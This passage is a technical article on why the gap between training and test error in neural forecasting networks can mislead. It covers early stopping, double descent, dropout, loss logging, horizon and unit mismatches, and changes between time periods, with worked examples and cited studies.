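where $H^x$ is the input Hessian. The left side is the gap for this kind of test data. A network that has bent its output to pass through noisy training points responds strongly to small changes in its inputs, so it has a large trace.

The measure has no natural threshold. By the definition above, the naive forecast has a trace of 2, because its squared error is the square of the last input minus the target. That is larger than the 1.41 for the overfitted one-layer network, so the published traces probably include a scaling factor and are useful only for comparing networks with each other. A low trace also doesn't imply a good forecast, since a network that always outputs a constant has a trace of zero. The expansion covers only test windows that are noisy copies of training windows, so it leaves out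 any change in the series between the training and test periods.

The trace was a less reliable way to identify the overtrained networks on real data. Borovykh and colleagues forecast daily changes in the S&P 500 share index from the last five daily changes in the index, an interest rate and a measure of market volatility. They trained on 13 months and tested on the next six. They also forecast daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne from the previous 20 days. Each figure is an average over 20 networks with different starting weights, and the batch size is the number of windows used for each update.

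| Series | Batch size | Test MSE, 5,000 iterations | Test MSE, 10,000 iterations | Trace, 5,000 | Trace, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 100 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| S&P 500 | 300 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Temperature | 10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Temperature | 100 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 200 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

Longer training raised the test error in all five comparisons and the trace in four. In the fifth, the S&P 500 with batches of 100, the trace didn't change while the test error rose by 6%. Among the S&P 500 networks that trained for 10,000 iterations, the higher trace went with the lower test error. The trace was a better indicator for the temperature series, where it more than tripled with longer training at every batch size. The S&P 500 networks are also weak evidence about overfitting, because they predicted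 the direction of the next day's change correctly between 49% and 51% of the time, which is about chance.

### Why stopping early can help

Early stopping uses validation error to decide when to end training. The software computes this error after each epoch (one pass through the training windows) and stops when it has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. It then returns the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), a patience of 20 epochs stops training at epoch 70 and returns the weights from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, the same run continues to epoch 140 and returns the weights from epoch 100, which have a lower validation loss.

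*Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) uses data from after the training period as the validation set for early stopping, because correlation between neighbouring observations would otherwise leak information between the two sets.

A least-squares model with a single weight is enough to explain why stopping early can help. Keep the assumptions behind the expected-gap formula, with $n$ windows and noise variance $s^2$, and write $v$ for $s^2/n$, the error that the model adds by fitting noise with its one weight. Let $a^2$ be the amount by which the exactly right weight would lower the error compared with a weight of zero. Training starts at zero and moves the weight towards its least-squares value. When it has covered a fraction $q$ of the way, the expected errors are

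$$\text{training error} = s^2 - v + (1-q)^2(a^2+v),$$

$$\text{test error} = s^2 + (1-q)^2a^2 + q^2v.$$

The training error falls until $q=1$, but the test error is lowest at $q = a^2/(a^2+v)$, so the best stopping point is earlier when the pattern is weak or the data are noisy. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about noise in a more general model.

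The gap between the two errors simplifies to $2qv$. It grows from the first step of training and does not depend on $a^2$, so it widens just as fast when the weight is picking up a strong pattern as when there is no pattern at all. If $a^2 = 3v$, the best stopping point is $q = 3/4$, when the gap has already reached three quarters of its final size. A forecaster who stopped as soon as the gap began to widen would stop almost immediately, well before that point.

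Stopping early limits how much noise the network learns from every window. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proposes a more targeted remedy. It leaves time steps out of the training loss if they are dominated by noise or distorted by unusual events such as sensor faults, on the grounds that fitting them makes the network worse on new data.

### Double descent

Double descent can occur as a network trains for longer, as well as when it has more weights. In this epoch-wise form, test error falls, rises and then falls again.

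The one-weight model can produce this pattern if it has several weights that train at different speeds. Take 200 windows and a noise variance of 1, so that $v = 0.005$. Suppose ten weights train quickly and each carries a weak pattern with $a^2 = 0.005$, while one weight trains very slowly and carries a strong pattern with $a^2 = 0.05$. If the weights do not interact, their contributions to the errors add up:

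| Stage of training | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.100 | 1.100 | 0 |
| Fast weights halfway | 1.025 | 1.075 | 0.050 |
| Fast weights fully fitted | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| Slow weight fully fitted as well | 0.945 | 1.055 | 0.110 |

The test error first falls because the fast weights learn their weak patterns, then rises because they fit noise, and finally falls to its lowest value when the slow weight learns the strong pattern. Early stopping with a short patience would return the model in the second row. The gap between training and test error does not predict the later improvement, and it is largest when the forecasts are best.

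*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) also analyses double descent as a combination of separate curves that each fall and then rise. It finds additional causes in two-layer networks, where the weights interact. Double descent also depends on the data. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained the same large models on two datasets to classify particle collisions. Double descent appeared with 7 million events in unequal classes but not with 800,000 events in balanced classes.

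### Training forecasting networks for 1,000 epochs

Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, looked for the same pattern in forecasting. They tested three Transformers designed for long forecasts (FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer) on nine public datasets covering subjects such as electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and influenza. Each dataset had four forecast horizons, giving 36 settings per network. The published results came from training for at most 10 epochs with a patience of 3. Assandri and colleagues raised both numbers to 1,000, except that FEDformer had a patience of 200 on three datasets.

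Assandri and colleagues found double descent in some runs. On the exchange-rate data, for example, Autoformer's validation loss rose from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100 and then fell below its earlier minimum. Other runs, such as Informer on traffic data, were still overfitting at epoch 1,000. They report that FEDformer improved in about 62.5% of benchmarks, by 6% on average, and that the longer runs set new records for Transformers in 50 of 72 comparisons.

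Their table of test errors gives a more mixed picture. Counting the settings in which longer training lowered the test MSE gives:

| Network | Settings with a lower test MSE after longer training |
|---|---|
| FEDformer | 23 of 36 |
| Autoformer | 19 of 36 |
| Informer | 17 of 36 |

For Autoformer and Informer, longer training helped about as often as it hurt, and it sometimes hurt a lot. On exchange rates at a horizon of 336 days, it raised Autoformer's test MSE from 0.509 to 1.08. The longer run had 1,000 epochs and a patience of 1,000, so early stopping never halted training and only selected the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Validation loss was a poor guide to the test period in this case, because the longer run had many more epochs to choose from and still ended up with a higher test error.

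The gains are also hard to attribute to double descent, or even to longer training alone. The original experiments lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, exponentially at every epoch. The updates soon became so small that many more epochs would have changed little. Assandri and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant after epoch 5, which changed the schedule along with the number of epochs. They also copied the scores for short training from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the experiments. The table has one number per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between random starting weights, so small differences such as 0.443 against 0.445 may be due to chance.

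### Later experiments on training length

More recent experiments with forecasting networks have given conflicting results about how much training is best. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained four networks with early stopping switched off and recorded the epoch with the lowest MAE, which was epoch 1 for Autoformer, 4 for iTransformer, 9 for NLinear and 40 for TSMixer. Autoformer's single epoch is far fewer than the 1,000 that Assandri and colleagues allowed. Each network's results also varied least, or nearly least, between repeated runs at its best epoch.

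*Learning What to Share* (2026) allowed up to 200 epochs and stopped most runs when progress levelled off. In one of its experiments with DLinear, a simple linear network, the typical run kept the weights from epoch 61, but the best weights from the first 30 epochs had already reduced error by 3.65%, compared with a final reduction of 3.86%. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) trained Transformers on share prices, stopping after two epochs without a better validation loss, then retrained them from their original starting weights for the chosen number of epochs. Only 59 of the 264 final models trained for more than five epochs.

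*Transformer Based Time-Series Forecasting for Stock* (2025) describes a run that early stopping with such a short patience would have ended too soon. The validation loss rose, plateaued and then fell slowly while the training loss was falling. The evidence is informal because it comes from hand tuning with one learning rate.

Lu, Meng and Chen (2025), in *ReNF*, found a different problem with early stopping. On many forecasting datasets, especially small ones, validation and test loss moved differently during training and sometimes in opposite directions, so the epoch with the best validation loss was often a poor choice for the test period. Their remedy is to evaluate a smoothed copy of the network. After every update, each weight in the copy becomes a weighted average of its previous value and the current value in the network that is being trained:

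$$\theta'_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta'_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{current}}.$$

With $\alpha$ between 0.99 and 0.999, the range Lu and colleagues searched, the smoothed copy averages over roughly the last 100 to 1,000 updates. Early stopping then uses the copy's validation loss, which fluctuates less. Averaged over four horizons, the smoothed copy had a lower test MSE on all eight datasets. The improvement ranged from about 1% on weather data to about 8% on ETTh2, a set of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, where the MSE fell from 0.355 to 0.327. Lu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the gains are so large.

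They also compared a simpler and a more complex version of the network, and the best choice depended on the data. On ETTh1, a small dataset, the complex version raised the test MSE from 0.391 to 0.435. On the much larger electricity dataset, the simple version raised it from 0.145 to 0.156. A network that is too small or too large for the data can thus reduce accuracy about as much as a badly chosen stopping point.

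### A correct warning about a useless model

Zheng and Layton (2026), in *Why Directly Learning Periodic Trajectories Can Fail*, describe a case in which the gap between training and test error correctly signaled a problem with continued training but could not reveal the main fault. Their networks learn to predict the repeating motion of an oscillating system from its parameters, such as the reaction rates in a biological clock, rather than from past values. Zheng and Layton also split the examples at random, so the experiment is about training in general and does not test forecasting directly.

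Zheng and Layton recorded one cycle of each system, starting some number of hours after a peak, and varied that delay. After a long delay, two systems with almost identical inputs can have nearly opposite targets. Suppose one has a period of 5 hours and the other 5.1 hours. After 100 hours, the first has completed 20 cycles and the second about 19.6, so the first is at its peak when the second is near its trough. If the network's output changes only gradually with its inputs, its best prediction for each system is that system's average over a whole cycle. The error of that prediction is the lower bound that Zheng and Layton derive.

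They trained the same type of network for 100 epochs with each delay, on 5,000 examples of one biological clock model and 10,000 of another, and repeated every run with five random seeds. With no delay, validation error reached its lowest point late in training, at about 0.1% of the floor or less. At long delays, it reached its lowest point within the first four epochs, at between 1.001 and 1.006 times the floor. Training error then kept falling while validation error rose to between 1.69 and 1.82 times the floor. A network that predicts waves of the right size but with unrelated timing should have an error near twice the floor, because the variation in its predictions adds to the variation in the targets.

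Anyone watching the two errors would have been right to conclude that the later training was harmful, and early stopping would have returned the best available weights. Those weights were still almost useless because they did little more than predict an average. Changing the targets so that every record began at a peak fixed this, and the network's training and validation errors were then both low and close together.

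Forecasting networks usually see recent values, which show where a cycle stands, so they may avoid this fault. But they face a similar one whenever their inputs contain little information about the target. On a random walk, for instance, a network trained to predict the next change can do no better than predict the average change. Its validation error is likely to be lowest early in training, and further training would only fit noise.

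### Deciding when to stop

A widening gap between training and test error alone is a poor reason to stop training, because the gap also widens while the forecasts are improving. A fixed margin between the two errors has the same weakness. In the double-descent example, only the last row has test error more than 10% above training error, and that row has the lowest test error of the four.

Validation error is a better guide because it falls when further training helps and rises when it hurts. A sustained rise is a good reason to keep the earlier weights. A much longer run might still beat them, but the evidence from Assandri and colleagues is too mixed to justify routinely using a hundred times more computation. A moderate patience setting uses less computation and helps avoid stopping at a temporary rise.

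A flat validation curve is less informative, particularly when forecasters will judge the model by a measure other than the training loss. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) trained Transformers to predict bursts of radiation from the Sun. For models that used three or six hours of past data, the validation loss had flattened by epoch 9 or 10, while the training loss was still falling. Yet in all nine combinations of input length and warning time, models trained for 10 epochs forecast the test events better than those trained for 7, with gains of 0.015 to 0.110 in a skill score that rewards correct alarms and penalises false ones. Training for 14 epochs instead of 7 gave gains of 0.017 to 0.130. The training loss measured the quality of the predicted probabilities, so the skill score could improve while the validation loss barely changed.

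The epoch with the lowest validation error is only the best one in its run. A forecaster can check whether the network has learned anything useful by then by comparing its error with that of a naive forecast or one that always predicts the average. If the network barely beats these baselines, a different stopping point is unlikely to help much, and the inputs, the targets or the network's design deserve attention first.

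## When the two errors are computed under different conditions

The training loss that software prints during training is usually not the training error of the finished model. The software computes it while the weights are still changing, often with random noise or extra terms that it leaves out on test data. In forecasting, the two errors can also be computed with different horizons, inputs or units. Any of these differences can reverse or inflate the gap between training and test error without changing how well the network forecasts.

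Several examples below use the same network. Its training error is 0.40 and its test error is 0.45 when a forecaster measures both the same way, so its gap is 0.05.

### Dropout and noise

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes dropout as the standard software libraries implement it. At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction $p$ of a layer's outputs to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the layer's average output the same. In evaluation mode, which is used for making forecasts, dropout leaves all the layer's outputs unchanged.

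The rescaling preserves the average forecast, but each individual forecast still varies at random, and this variation adds to the squared error. Suppose a forecast is the sum of ten contributions $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$ from the last hidden layer, and dropout acts on that layer. Then

$$\text{expected training MSE with dropout} = \text{MSE without dropout} + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{j=1}^{10} c_j^2 ,$$

with the sum averaged over the training windows. If every contribution has a size of 0.3, the squares add up to 0.9. A dropout rate of 10% then adds 0.10 to the training error, so the example network logs 0.50 and its gap appears to be −0.05. A rate of 20% would add 0.225 and a rate of 50% would add 0.9.

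Noise layers, which add random values to a network's inputs or hidden values, usually raise the training loss for the same reason. *Model training APIs*, part of the documentation for the Python neural network library Keras, states that neither noise nor dropout layers affect the validation loss. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values with the mean and variance of the current batch during training and with stored averages afterwards, which can widen or narrow the gap.

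*Study of Dropout in PointPillars with 3D Object Detection* (2024) comes closest to measuring the effect of dropout directly. It computed the loss of an object-detection network on the same training data with dropout on and off. The two loss curves were nearly identical at low dropout rates, and the gap between them grew as the rate rose, as the formula predicts.

Other experiments compare networks trained with and without dropout, which mixes this effect with changes in the weights themselves. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, trains an image classifier both ways. With dropout, the training error was much higher than without it and exceeded the validation error, which was about the same in both cases. *Performance of recurrent neural networks with Monte Carlo dropout* trained LSTM and GRU networks, which are similar in design, on medical imaging data. Without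 dropout, the training and validation losses differed widely for about the first 40 epochs. Dropout rates of 25% and 50% largely removed that difference.

Even a low dropout rate can reverse the gap between training and validation loss. In *Deep Spatiotemporal Clutter Filtering of Transthoracic Echocardiographic Images* (2024), networks that cleaned up heart scans had a lower validation loss than training loss with 5% dropout. When they were retrained without dropout, their validation loss was higher than their training loss. The paper interprets this change as a higher risk of overfitting, but it also reports that both losses were lower without dropout. The lower validation loss means that the networks without dropout were not the overfitted ones.

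### Weight penalties

A weight penalty keeps the weights small during training by adding a term to the loss that grows with their size. In the example network, a penalty of 0.08 brings the training loss to 0.48. Subtracting this from a test error of 0.45, computed from the forecasts alone, gives a gap of −0.03.

Whether the validation loss also contains the penalty depends on the software. According to the Keras FAQ, weight penalties, like dropout, affect the training loss but not the test loss. However, the Keras function that computes the loss adds all the penalties to it, and the test step calls the same function in *Add TF evaluate() flow*, the code change that introduced testing. In the example, Keras would therefore log 0.48 and 0.53. The gap of 0.05 is correct, but both losses are too high to compare with errors from another source.

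The penalty can also distort comparisons between networks. In the forum post *Be careful when using loss function value to compare models*, a Keras user describes losing several days of computing time this way. The best loss without a penalty was 0.16, so the user stopped runs whose loss stayed above 0.2, but some networks with a penalty did better on the plain measure. The user solved the problem by adding the plain measure as a separate metric.

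Some software shrinks the weights slightly at every update instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the logged loss needs no correction for it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* derives both forms of the method.

### Averaging over an epoch

The training loss that Keras displays is an average over all the batches in an epoch, while the validation loss is computed with the network at the end of the epoch. If the training loss falls evenly from 0.60 to 0.40 during an epoch, Keras reports 0.50. If the validation loss is then 0.45, the gap appears to be −0.05, although it is 0.05 when measured against the training loss at the end of the epoch. If the training loss rises during an epoch, for instance because the learning rate is too high, the averaging makes the gap look larger than it is.

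The effect is largest early in training, when the network improves fastest. PyImageSearch, a commercial tutorial site, trained a small image classifier on 60,000 images and published the log:

| Epoch | Logged training loss | Validation loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5433 | 0.3281 | −0.2152 |
| 2 | 0.3396 | 0.2726 | −0.0670 |
| 5 | 0.2534 | 0.2245 | −0.0289 |
| 21 | 0.1797 | 0.1879 | 0.0082 |
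| 25 | 0.1734 | 0.1871 | 0.0137 |

The tutorial suggests shifting the training curve half an epoch earlier, because the logged average describes the network roughly halfway through the epoch. The training loss at the end of epoch 1 then becomes about 0.44, the midpoint of the first two logged values, which removes about half of the difference from the validation loss. The shift probably undercorrects, since the loss falls fastest at the start, but dropout or an easier validation set could also explain part of the remaining difference.

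Forecasting studies often report losses logged during training. In *Macroeconomic-aware forecasting of construction costs in developing countries*, an LSTM network reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 25, when the MSE was 0.0000127 on the validation data and 0.0000157 on the training data. If the training figure is an average over the epoch, it may overstate the error at the epoch's end. The 19% lower validation error is then only weak evidence that the validation period was easier to forecast.

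Averaging can also delay a warning from the MathWorks app described earlier, which uses an average of recent training losses. If that average covered the fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and came to 0.50, a validation loss of 0.53 would be 6% above it, within the app's 10% margin, but 32% above the network's current training loss.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its examples, such as windows with added noise. These are usually harder to predict, which lowers the gap. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the targets raises the expected training MSE by 0.09, so the example network's logged training MSE is 0.49, compared with a test error of 0.45.

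Chadha (2020), in *Training Loss > Validation Loss?*, gives an example from image recognition in which one random crop in ten misses the object the network has to recognize. As a check, Chadha suggests augmenting the validation data in the same way, but not when using the validation loss for early stopping or for comparing models, because only the original data matter there.

Augmentation can also make training examples easier to predict. Some methods average two windows to create a new one. The average of two independent targets has half the noise variance of a single target, so the training error falls and the gap between training and test error widens.

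### One-step training and multi-step testing

Forecast error usually grows with the horizon, even for the best possible model. In a series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the best possible forecast has an MSE of 1.00 one step ahead, 2.47 three steps ahead and 4.84 twelve steps ahead. Subtracting the one-step training error from the twelve-step test error would therefore give a gap of 3.84 even for that forecast.

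The opposite mistake is also possible. Many networks forecast all the steps up to the horizon at once and train on the average error over those steps. For this series, the average error over twelve steps is 3.54, so comparing it with a one-step test error of 1.00 gives a gap of −2.54.

The same difference in horizon can go unnoticed in networks that forecast one step at a time. They often train with teacher forcing, in which the network receives the true previous value at every step, whatever it predicted. When it forecasts twelve unknown values, it has to use its own forecasts as inputs, so its errors carry forward.

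Suppose the fitted model multiplies the last value by 0.95 instead of 0.9. This mistake increases the error at $h$ steps by $5.26(0.95^h - 0.9^h)^2$, where 5.26 is the variance of the series. The increase is only 0.013 at one step but 0.35 at twelve, so the mistake matters for long forecasts but barely changes the one-step training error. The gap between the one-step training error and the twelve-step test error is 4.18, of which 3.84 comes from the longer horizon and 0.34 from the wrong multiplier.

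Evaluation mode does not fix this if the input data include the true previous values. The forecaster has to run the model on its own forecasts over the training period as well, starting from many different origins.

Inputs can also differ between training and testing. An electricity model may be trained on measured temperatures but tested on forecast temperatures, which are less accurate. This widens the gap between training and test error.

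### Units and error measures

Forecasters usually scale a series before training, for instance by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. The logged training loss is then in scaled units. For a load series with a standard deviation of 50 kilowatts (kW), a scaled MSE of 0.04 equals 100 kW². Comparing 0.04 with a test MSE of 110 kW² makes the gap look very large, when the test error is only 10% higher. For a series with a standard deviation well below 1, such as many exchange rates, the same mistake makes the gap look smaller than it is.

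Scaling each period by its own standard deviation is harder to notice. If the errors are 10 kW in both periods but the standard deviation is 50 kW in training and 100 kW in testing, the scaled MSEs are 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap is negative although the errors are equal. *A Comparative Study of Multi-Scale Hybrid Deep Learning Frameworks*, which forecasts daily electricity load in Pakistan, avoids both problems. It estimates the scaling only from the 5,216 days in its fitting set, applies the same scaling to the later periods, and converts the forecasts back to kilowatts before computing any error.

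The training loss may also be a different measure from the one in the final report. The table shows four measures of the same forecasts, assuming normally distributed errors with mean zero. The quantile loss for the median, a common training loss for networks that forecast a range of outcomes, is always half the MAE.

| Measure | Errors with standard deviation 0.5 | Errors with standard deviation 2 |
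|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| MAE | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Quantile loss for the median | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A network that forecasts equally well in the training and test periods could have a training MSE of 0.25 and a test MAE of 0.40, which looks like overfitting. With larger errors, the same two measures would be 4.00 and 1.60, so the training figure would be the higher one.

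Weighting individual examples also changes what the training loss measures. Keras lets a forecaster give each time step of each window its own weight in the training loss, but leaves those weights out of ordinary metrics. The logged loss is higher than the unweighted error if hard periods get larger weights, and lower if easy periods do.

Batches can distort the result further. A reply to Ays in the PyTorch forum thread *Validation loss is way Lower than the training loss* points out that a loss summed over each batch is smaller when the validation batches are smaller. Averaging the root-mean-square errors of separate batches also gives too low a figure. Two batches of equal size with MSEs of 1 and 9 have an average root-mean-square error of 2.00, but the root-mean-square error over all their windows is 2.24.

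### Recomputing both errors on equal terms

The same reply to Ays suggests running the training set through the validation code. For forecasting, the full procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights that will make the real forecasts, usually those from the epoch that early stopping selected.
2. Switch the network to evaluation mode. Keras does this automatically in its `evaluate()` and `predict()` functions, while PyTorch needs a call to `model.eval()`. The PyTorch setting `torch.no_grad()` is not a substitute, because it only stops the library from recording gradients and leaves dropout on.
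3. Forecast the original training windows, without augmentation, and the test windows. Use the same horizons and the same kinds of input for both, and feed the model its own forecasts wherever it would have to use them in practice.
4. Convert all the forecasts to the same units, using the scaling from the training period.
5. Compute one error measure from the saved forecasts, over all the windows of each part at once. Leave out weight penalties and training weights, and compute the measure for each horizon separately as well as overall.

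If the training set is too large for this, a random sample of its windows is enough.

In the question-and-answer post *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) describes training a GRU network to predict one of four time series from past values of all four. After 20 epochs, Keras logged a training loss of 18.93, while the test loss was 11.98, or 6.95 lower. Recomputing the loss on the training data gave 16.17, which narrowed the gap to 4.19.

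Averaging over the epoch probably does not explain the whole correction of 2.76. If it did, and the loss fell evenly, the loss would have dropped from about 21.7 to 16.2 within the twentieth epoch, which would be unusually fast so late in training. Dropout is another possible cause, though mgilson does not mention using it.

Recomputing the training loss can also reveal a larger positive gap. On another forum, Seemant's *Train_loss at training is much more than the actual train_loss* reports an image classifier with a logged training loss of 0.137 and a validation loss of 0.178. The recomputed training loss was 0.0155 and the validation loss stayed the same, so the gap was 0.163 instead of 0.041. The larger gap doesn't mean the classifier is worse, but it does show that the classifier fitted its training data more closely than the logged loss suggested.

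The procedure cannot remove the ordinary optimism of training error or any real difference between the two sets of data. *Estimating Historical Hourly Traffic Volumes via Machine Learning and Vehicle Probe Data* (2017) reports a much smaller MAE in validation than in training for a model validated on a road station with far less traffic than the others. As with the airline series, the same percentage error is larger in absolute terms at a higher level, so the difference would remain even if the two errors were recomputed carefully. The −4.19 that remains in mgilson's example could likewise come from an easier test period, or it could come from chance or leakage.

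## When the test period is easier or harder than the training period

Even when both errors are computed on equal terms, they come from different periods. A calmer test period lowers test error and a rougher one raises it, whether or not the model has overfitted. In *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber attribute a test error well above the training error to either non-stationary data or overfitting, and say that a model with fewer parameters will then work better. That advice suits overfitting, but a smaller model cannot remove the error added by a rougher test period.

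### How a change in noise moves the gap

The linear model from the theory section, with 20 weights and 200 windows, has an expected training error of 0.9 when the noise variance is 1. Let the noise variance change to $s_{\text{test}}^2$ in the test period, while the pattern and the spread of the inputs stay the same. The noise absorbed in training still adds 0.1 to the test error, and the new noise comes on top. In general, with $p$ weights, $n$ windows and a training noise variance of $s^2$,

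$$\text{expected gap} = \frac{2s^2p}{n} + \left(s_{\text{test}}^2 - s^2\right).$$

The first term comes from fitting and the bracket from the change of period.

| Standard deviation of test noise | Training error | Test error | Gap | From fitting | From the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.16 | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.54 | +0.64 | +0.20 | +0.44 |

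The model is the same in every row and has fitted the same amount of noise. If the standard deviation of the noise falls by about 11%, the model's expected gap is zero, and if it rises by 20%, the test error is 71% above the training error. Validation data usually come from a third period, so the three errors can be in any order. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 in the validation period and 0.8 in the test period, this model would have a training error of 0.90, a validation error of 1.54 and a test error of 0.74, even though nothing had gone wrong.

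Outliers in the training period can also reverse the gap, making training error higher than test error. Suppose 1,000 training windows have a noise variance of 1, and in five of them a strike or a sensor fault moves the target by 10. A model that ignores these shocks has a training MSE of 1.5, with 0.5 of it from the shocks. If the test period has no shocks, the test MSE is 1.0. The MAE of the same forecasts is 0.84 in training and 0.80 in testing, so the reversed gap shrinks from a third of the training error to about a twentieth. A reversed gap that is large in MSE and nearly absent in MAE points to a few extreme windows, and a plot of the training errors by date will usually show which ones.

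### Simulated series with a known best forecast

On real data nobody knows the noise variance, so the split in the table is out of reach. On simulated data it is exact. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, generated series from known equations, which gave them the best possible forecast $\mu$ at every step. The expected squared error of any other forecast $\hat{y}$ then has two parts,

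$$E\left[(y-\hat{y})^2\right] = v + (\hat{y}-\mu)^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance that no forecaster could have predicted. They checked the method on cases with known answers. When they made the shocks larger and left the predictable pattern alone, the method assigned all but 0.2% of the rise in error to $v$. When they deleted the model's most recent input instead, it assigned the whole rise to the distance from the best forecast.

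The experiment closest to a training and test split used four linked series. Lin and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and strengthened the links between the series partway through, from 0.18 to 0.26, 0.34 or 0.42. Stronger links spread each shock further, so the series became noisier. Across six models and the three strengths, the models' distance from the best forecast accounted for 0.7% to 3.9% of the rise in expected error. Comparing errors before and after the change would have shown a positive gap for every model, almost none of it due to how well the models forecast. The systems were linear with normally distributed noise, and other kinds of change could degrade the models' forecasts more.

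Error and forecast quality can even move in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues also ran 24 forecasting methods on pairs of single series, one ordinary and one altered. Where outliers raised the later noise level, 19 of the 24 had a higher MSE on the altered series but a lower error relative to the unavoidable variance. Where the series switched more often between regimes, 14 had a higher MSE but came closer to the best possible forecast. In new simulations with four methods, this second result held only at long horizons. The methods that needed training were trained separately on each series of a pair, so these counts describe how MSE behaves, not training–test gaps.

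### Dividing by the naive forecast's error

A forecaster with real data can use the naive forecast's error as a rough gauge of how hard each period is to predict, since the naive forecast has no weights to overfit. Suppose a model has an MAE of 12 on the training period and 9 on the test period, a gap of −3 (test minus training). How to interpret that gap depends on the naive forecast's error on the same windows.

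| | Training period | Test period, case A | Test period, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's MAE | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Naive forecast's MAE | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

In case A, both forecasts' errors were a quarter lower in the test period than in the training period, so the model kept its advantage over the naive forecast. In case B, the naive forecast's error halved, and the model did worse than the naive forecast, which needs no training, even though the model's own error fell and its gap is still −3.

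The denominator has to come from the same period as the error it divides. The popular mean absolute scaled error (MASE), as Hewamalage and colleagues define it, instead divides the model's errors by the naive forecast's average one-step error on the training data. Here that means dividing everything by 16, which gives 0.75 for the training period and 0.56 for the test period in both case A and case B, so MASE can't be used to distinguish them. MASE makes series with different units comparable, but if the test error is lower than the training error, it stays lower after scaling. MASE also divides errors at longer horizons by a one-step error. On a random walk, the naive forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so its MASE would be about 3.5 at twelve steps.

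*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) avoids the first problem by dividing the model's MASE by that of a seasonal naive forecast, with a season of 12 for monthly data and 7 for daily data. For a single series, it is simpler to divide the model's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE. The naive forecast should use the same horizon as the model. On a seasonal series, it should also use the value from one season earlier, because almost any model looks good against a non-seasonal naive forecast. It is also safer to average each forecast's errors before dividing. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that dividing step by step gives great weight to the steps where the benchmark was almost exactly right.

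The ratio is misleading when a change in the series affects the naive forecast differently from other forecasts. For example, each value in a series might be $\phi$ times the previous one plus noise with variance 1, where $\phi$ is 0.5 in the training period and 0.9 in the test period.

| One-step MSE | Training period | Test period | Ratio to naive, training | Ratio to naive, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
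| Naive forecast | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible forecast in each period | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Model that learned $\phi = 0.5$ exactly | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The naive forecast's error was 21% lower in the test period than in the training period, but a perfect forecaster's error was the same in both. The ratio of the perfect forecaster's error to the naive forecast's error therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.95. When a series moves slowly, there is less room to improve on repeating the last value. The model in the bottom row has a large positive gap without overfitting, because it learned the training pattern without error and the pattern then changed.

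US inflation behaved somewhat like this. After the mid-1980s it became much less volatile and the error of naive forecasts fell sharply, but forecasting models lost much of their advantage over the naive forecast. A model trained on the 1970s and tested on the 1990s could thus have a lower error in testing than in training, yet do worse relative to the naive forecast. How much harder inflation became to forecast depends on the benchmark. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* accepts that, since the mid-1980s, models built on past inflation and economic slack have hardly improved on an ordinary autoregression. But it finds little change in accuracy when the benchmark is a noncausal autoregression, which lets a value depend on later values as well as earlier ones.

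### Splitting the gap with held-out windows

To measure the fitting part directly, the forecaster needs data that the model has not seen but that come from the training period. Setting aside some windows there before training gives a third error, and the gap splits in two:

$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{\left(E_{\text{held out}} - E_{\text{train}}\right)}_{\text{fitting}} + \underbrace{\left(E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{held out}}\right)}_{\text{period}}.$$

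With errors of 0.30 on the training windows, 0.33 on the held-out windows and 0.24 on the test windows, the gap between training and test error is −0.06, made up of +0.03 from fitting and −0.09 from the period. The model fit some accidents of its training data, but the easier test period hid this. The 0.03 excess is 10% of the training error, which is what a sound linear model with about 21 windows per weight would have. It counts as overfitting if a simpler or less trained model has a lower error on the held-out windows.

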